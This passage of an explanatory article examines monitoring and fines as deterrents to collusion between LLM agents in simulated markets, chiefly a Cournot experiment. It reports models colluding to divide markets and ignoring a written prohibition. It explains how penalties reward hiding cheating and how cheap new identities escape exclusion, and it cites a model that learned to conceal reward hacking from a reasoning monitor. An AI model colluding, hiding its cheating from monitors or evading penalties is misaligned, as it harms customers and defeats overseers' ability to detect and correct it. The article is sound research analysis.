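|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | 0 | Can't deter alone |
| First fine, 35% of the round's profit | $630 | 1.8 times | 56% |
| Second fine, 75% | $1,350 | 3.8 times | 26% |
| Third fine, 100% | $1,800 | 5.1 times | 20% |
| Suspension for five rounds | About $7,220 in competitive profit | 20 times | 5% |

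Every fine was at least $200. Two rounds of improved behaviour earned a firm a credit that lowered its next fine by one level, and continued improvement restored a clean record. On average, the first warning or fine took effect around the fifth round. By then, two firms that had divided the market perfectly from the start would have gained about $1,420 each, more than twice the first fine, so early collusion could be profitable unless heavier fines followed.

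The team compared these penalties with no intervention and with a written prohibition telling the agents not to collude, divide the market or restrict output. It ran each condition 90 times, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings.

| Condition | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50.0% | 71.1% | $79,829 |
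| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 68.9% | $76,711 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% | $66,815 |

Monitoring and penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. The prohibition had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The threat of penalties wasn't enough on its own, and the program had to act against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and granted only 30 credits. The experiment didn't test whether rehabilitation added anything to the fines.

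Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were testing their own framework, and they chose its settings after trial runs, although the reported results come from later runs. Their measure of success also favoured the framework, because they scored collusion by market concentration and specialisation, which the monitoring program also checked. The program sent firms notices with their current status and advice to make both products. An agent that followed this advice would have got a better score even if it ignored the fines. To isolate the effect of the penalties, the team would have needed a condition with the same notices and no fines. Lower profits are not conclusive evidence of less collusion, because the fines were deducted from them.

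### Mistaking specialisation for collusion

A deeper problem with the scoring is that specialisation can benefit customers. Lin and colleagues, who used older models, reported that firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this with opposite products, 85 units of each reach the market at a price of $57.50, compared with 73 units at about $63.30 under ordinary Cournot competition. Customers would pay less, and the firms would earn slightly less than by competing. Yet the scoring would classify this as severe collusion, because it measures how the firms divide production, not how much they produce.

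Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of separating harmful collusion from useful cooperation the boundary problem. They warn that heavy penalties can make agents avoid legitimate coordination. Like other effects of false positives, this harms everyone who would have benefited from the cooperation. In a Cournot market, a detector that used prices and total output as well as specialisation would produce fewer false positives, but many other tasks have no competitive benchmark for comparison.

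### Finding the culprit

A fine changes behaviour only if it reaches someone or something that can respond. In a human cartel, investigators can often trace a decision to particular managers. Idowu and colleagues note that when AI agents collude, it's extremely hard to identify which part of a model or its training was responsible, or to tell intended coordination from a profitable habit that an agent found by chance. A fine could punish the company that deployed the agent for behaviour the company never programmed. The fine could still deter collusion if the company can switch to different software and knows which software will behave better.

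Penalties can also target the agent directly. Idowu and colleagues suggest cutting off its communication, memory or tools, and restricting or ending its access to a market. These measures limit the harm an agent can do even if it never learns from them. Idowu and colleagues also suggest a version of the leniency programmes used against cartels.

Exclusion works only while the agent keeps the same identity. A developer can copy an agent, change it slightly and release it under a new name for almost nothing, and nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a different one. If exclusion would cost an agent 36 in future earnings but a new identity costs 1, the effective penalty is 1. A market could fix this by requiring every newcomer to pay a deposit large enough to meet the deterrence condition. This works against any number of copies if each needs its own deposit, but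 it also shuts out honest newcomers who can't afford one.

Copies of a model might also collude more easily with each other, since they tend to make similar decisions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no sign of this in their Cournot market, where pairs of the same model colluded about as much as mixed pairs.

### Training that rewards concealment

Only detected cheating is penalised, so penalties also give an agent a reason to avoid detection. Suppose cheating gains 12, the fine is 30 and the chance of detection is 50%. The expected fine is 15, which outweighs the gain. If the agent can cut the chance of detection to 20% by spending 2 on hiding, the expected fine plus that spending is only 8, and cheating becomes profitable. A fine of 60 would raise the total to 14 and deter cheating again, until the agent found a better way to hide.

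People and firms can also hide cheating, but training can make an AI agent more likely to hide it without the agent planning to. If developers lower an agent's score whenever a detector flags it, training favours any change that reduces flags, whether the agent has stopped cheating or only become harder to catch. Idowu and colleagues list this adaptation among the main obstacles to controlling collusion. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an example with a single model. They penalised it during training when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated on programming tasks, but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

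A fall in detected cheating during training is weak evidence that cheating has fallen. Developers can get better evidence from a separate check that they never use to score the agent, because training then cannot directly adapt the agent to that check.

### From simulations to deployed agents

In most of these experiments, the agents could act against the intent of the rules but couldn't break them. In *Bias Cascade*, for example, agents could submit only valid moves and couldn't alter anyone's resources. A deployed agent with access to other software may have options that its designers never considered, including ways to interfere with monitoring or avoid paying a fine. The simulations also supplied accurate records of each agent's actions, whereas a real enforcer has to collect them.

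An agent's response to a penalty also depends on the goal it has been given. Seyedin and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own earnings, and the agents in the Cournot market had to maximise long-run profit. Tokens have no value to a language model outside such instructions, so a fine that deterred a model in the experiment might have no effect if a company deployed the same model with a different goal.

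We also learn less from repeating a game with one model than from repeating it with different people. The Cournot experiment had 90 runs in each condition but only three models, so its results could reflect tendencies those models share. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues partly accounted for this by also treating each of the six pairings as one observation. An improvement in all six would still be unlikely by chance, but newer models could respond differently.

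Companies also choose, retrain and replace their agents in response to profits and penalties, and none of these simulations included that process. Field evidence on pricing software is a partial substitute. *Learning to Charge More* cites a 2024 study of petrol stations, which found that adopting such software raised profit margins only in markets with more than one station. A station without local rivals has nobody to collude with, so this pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. The study measured the software's effect on margins, so it doesn't show how large a fine would have been needed to prevent that effect.
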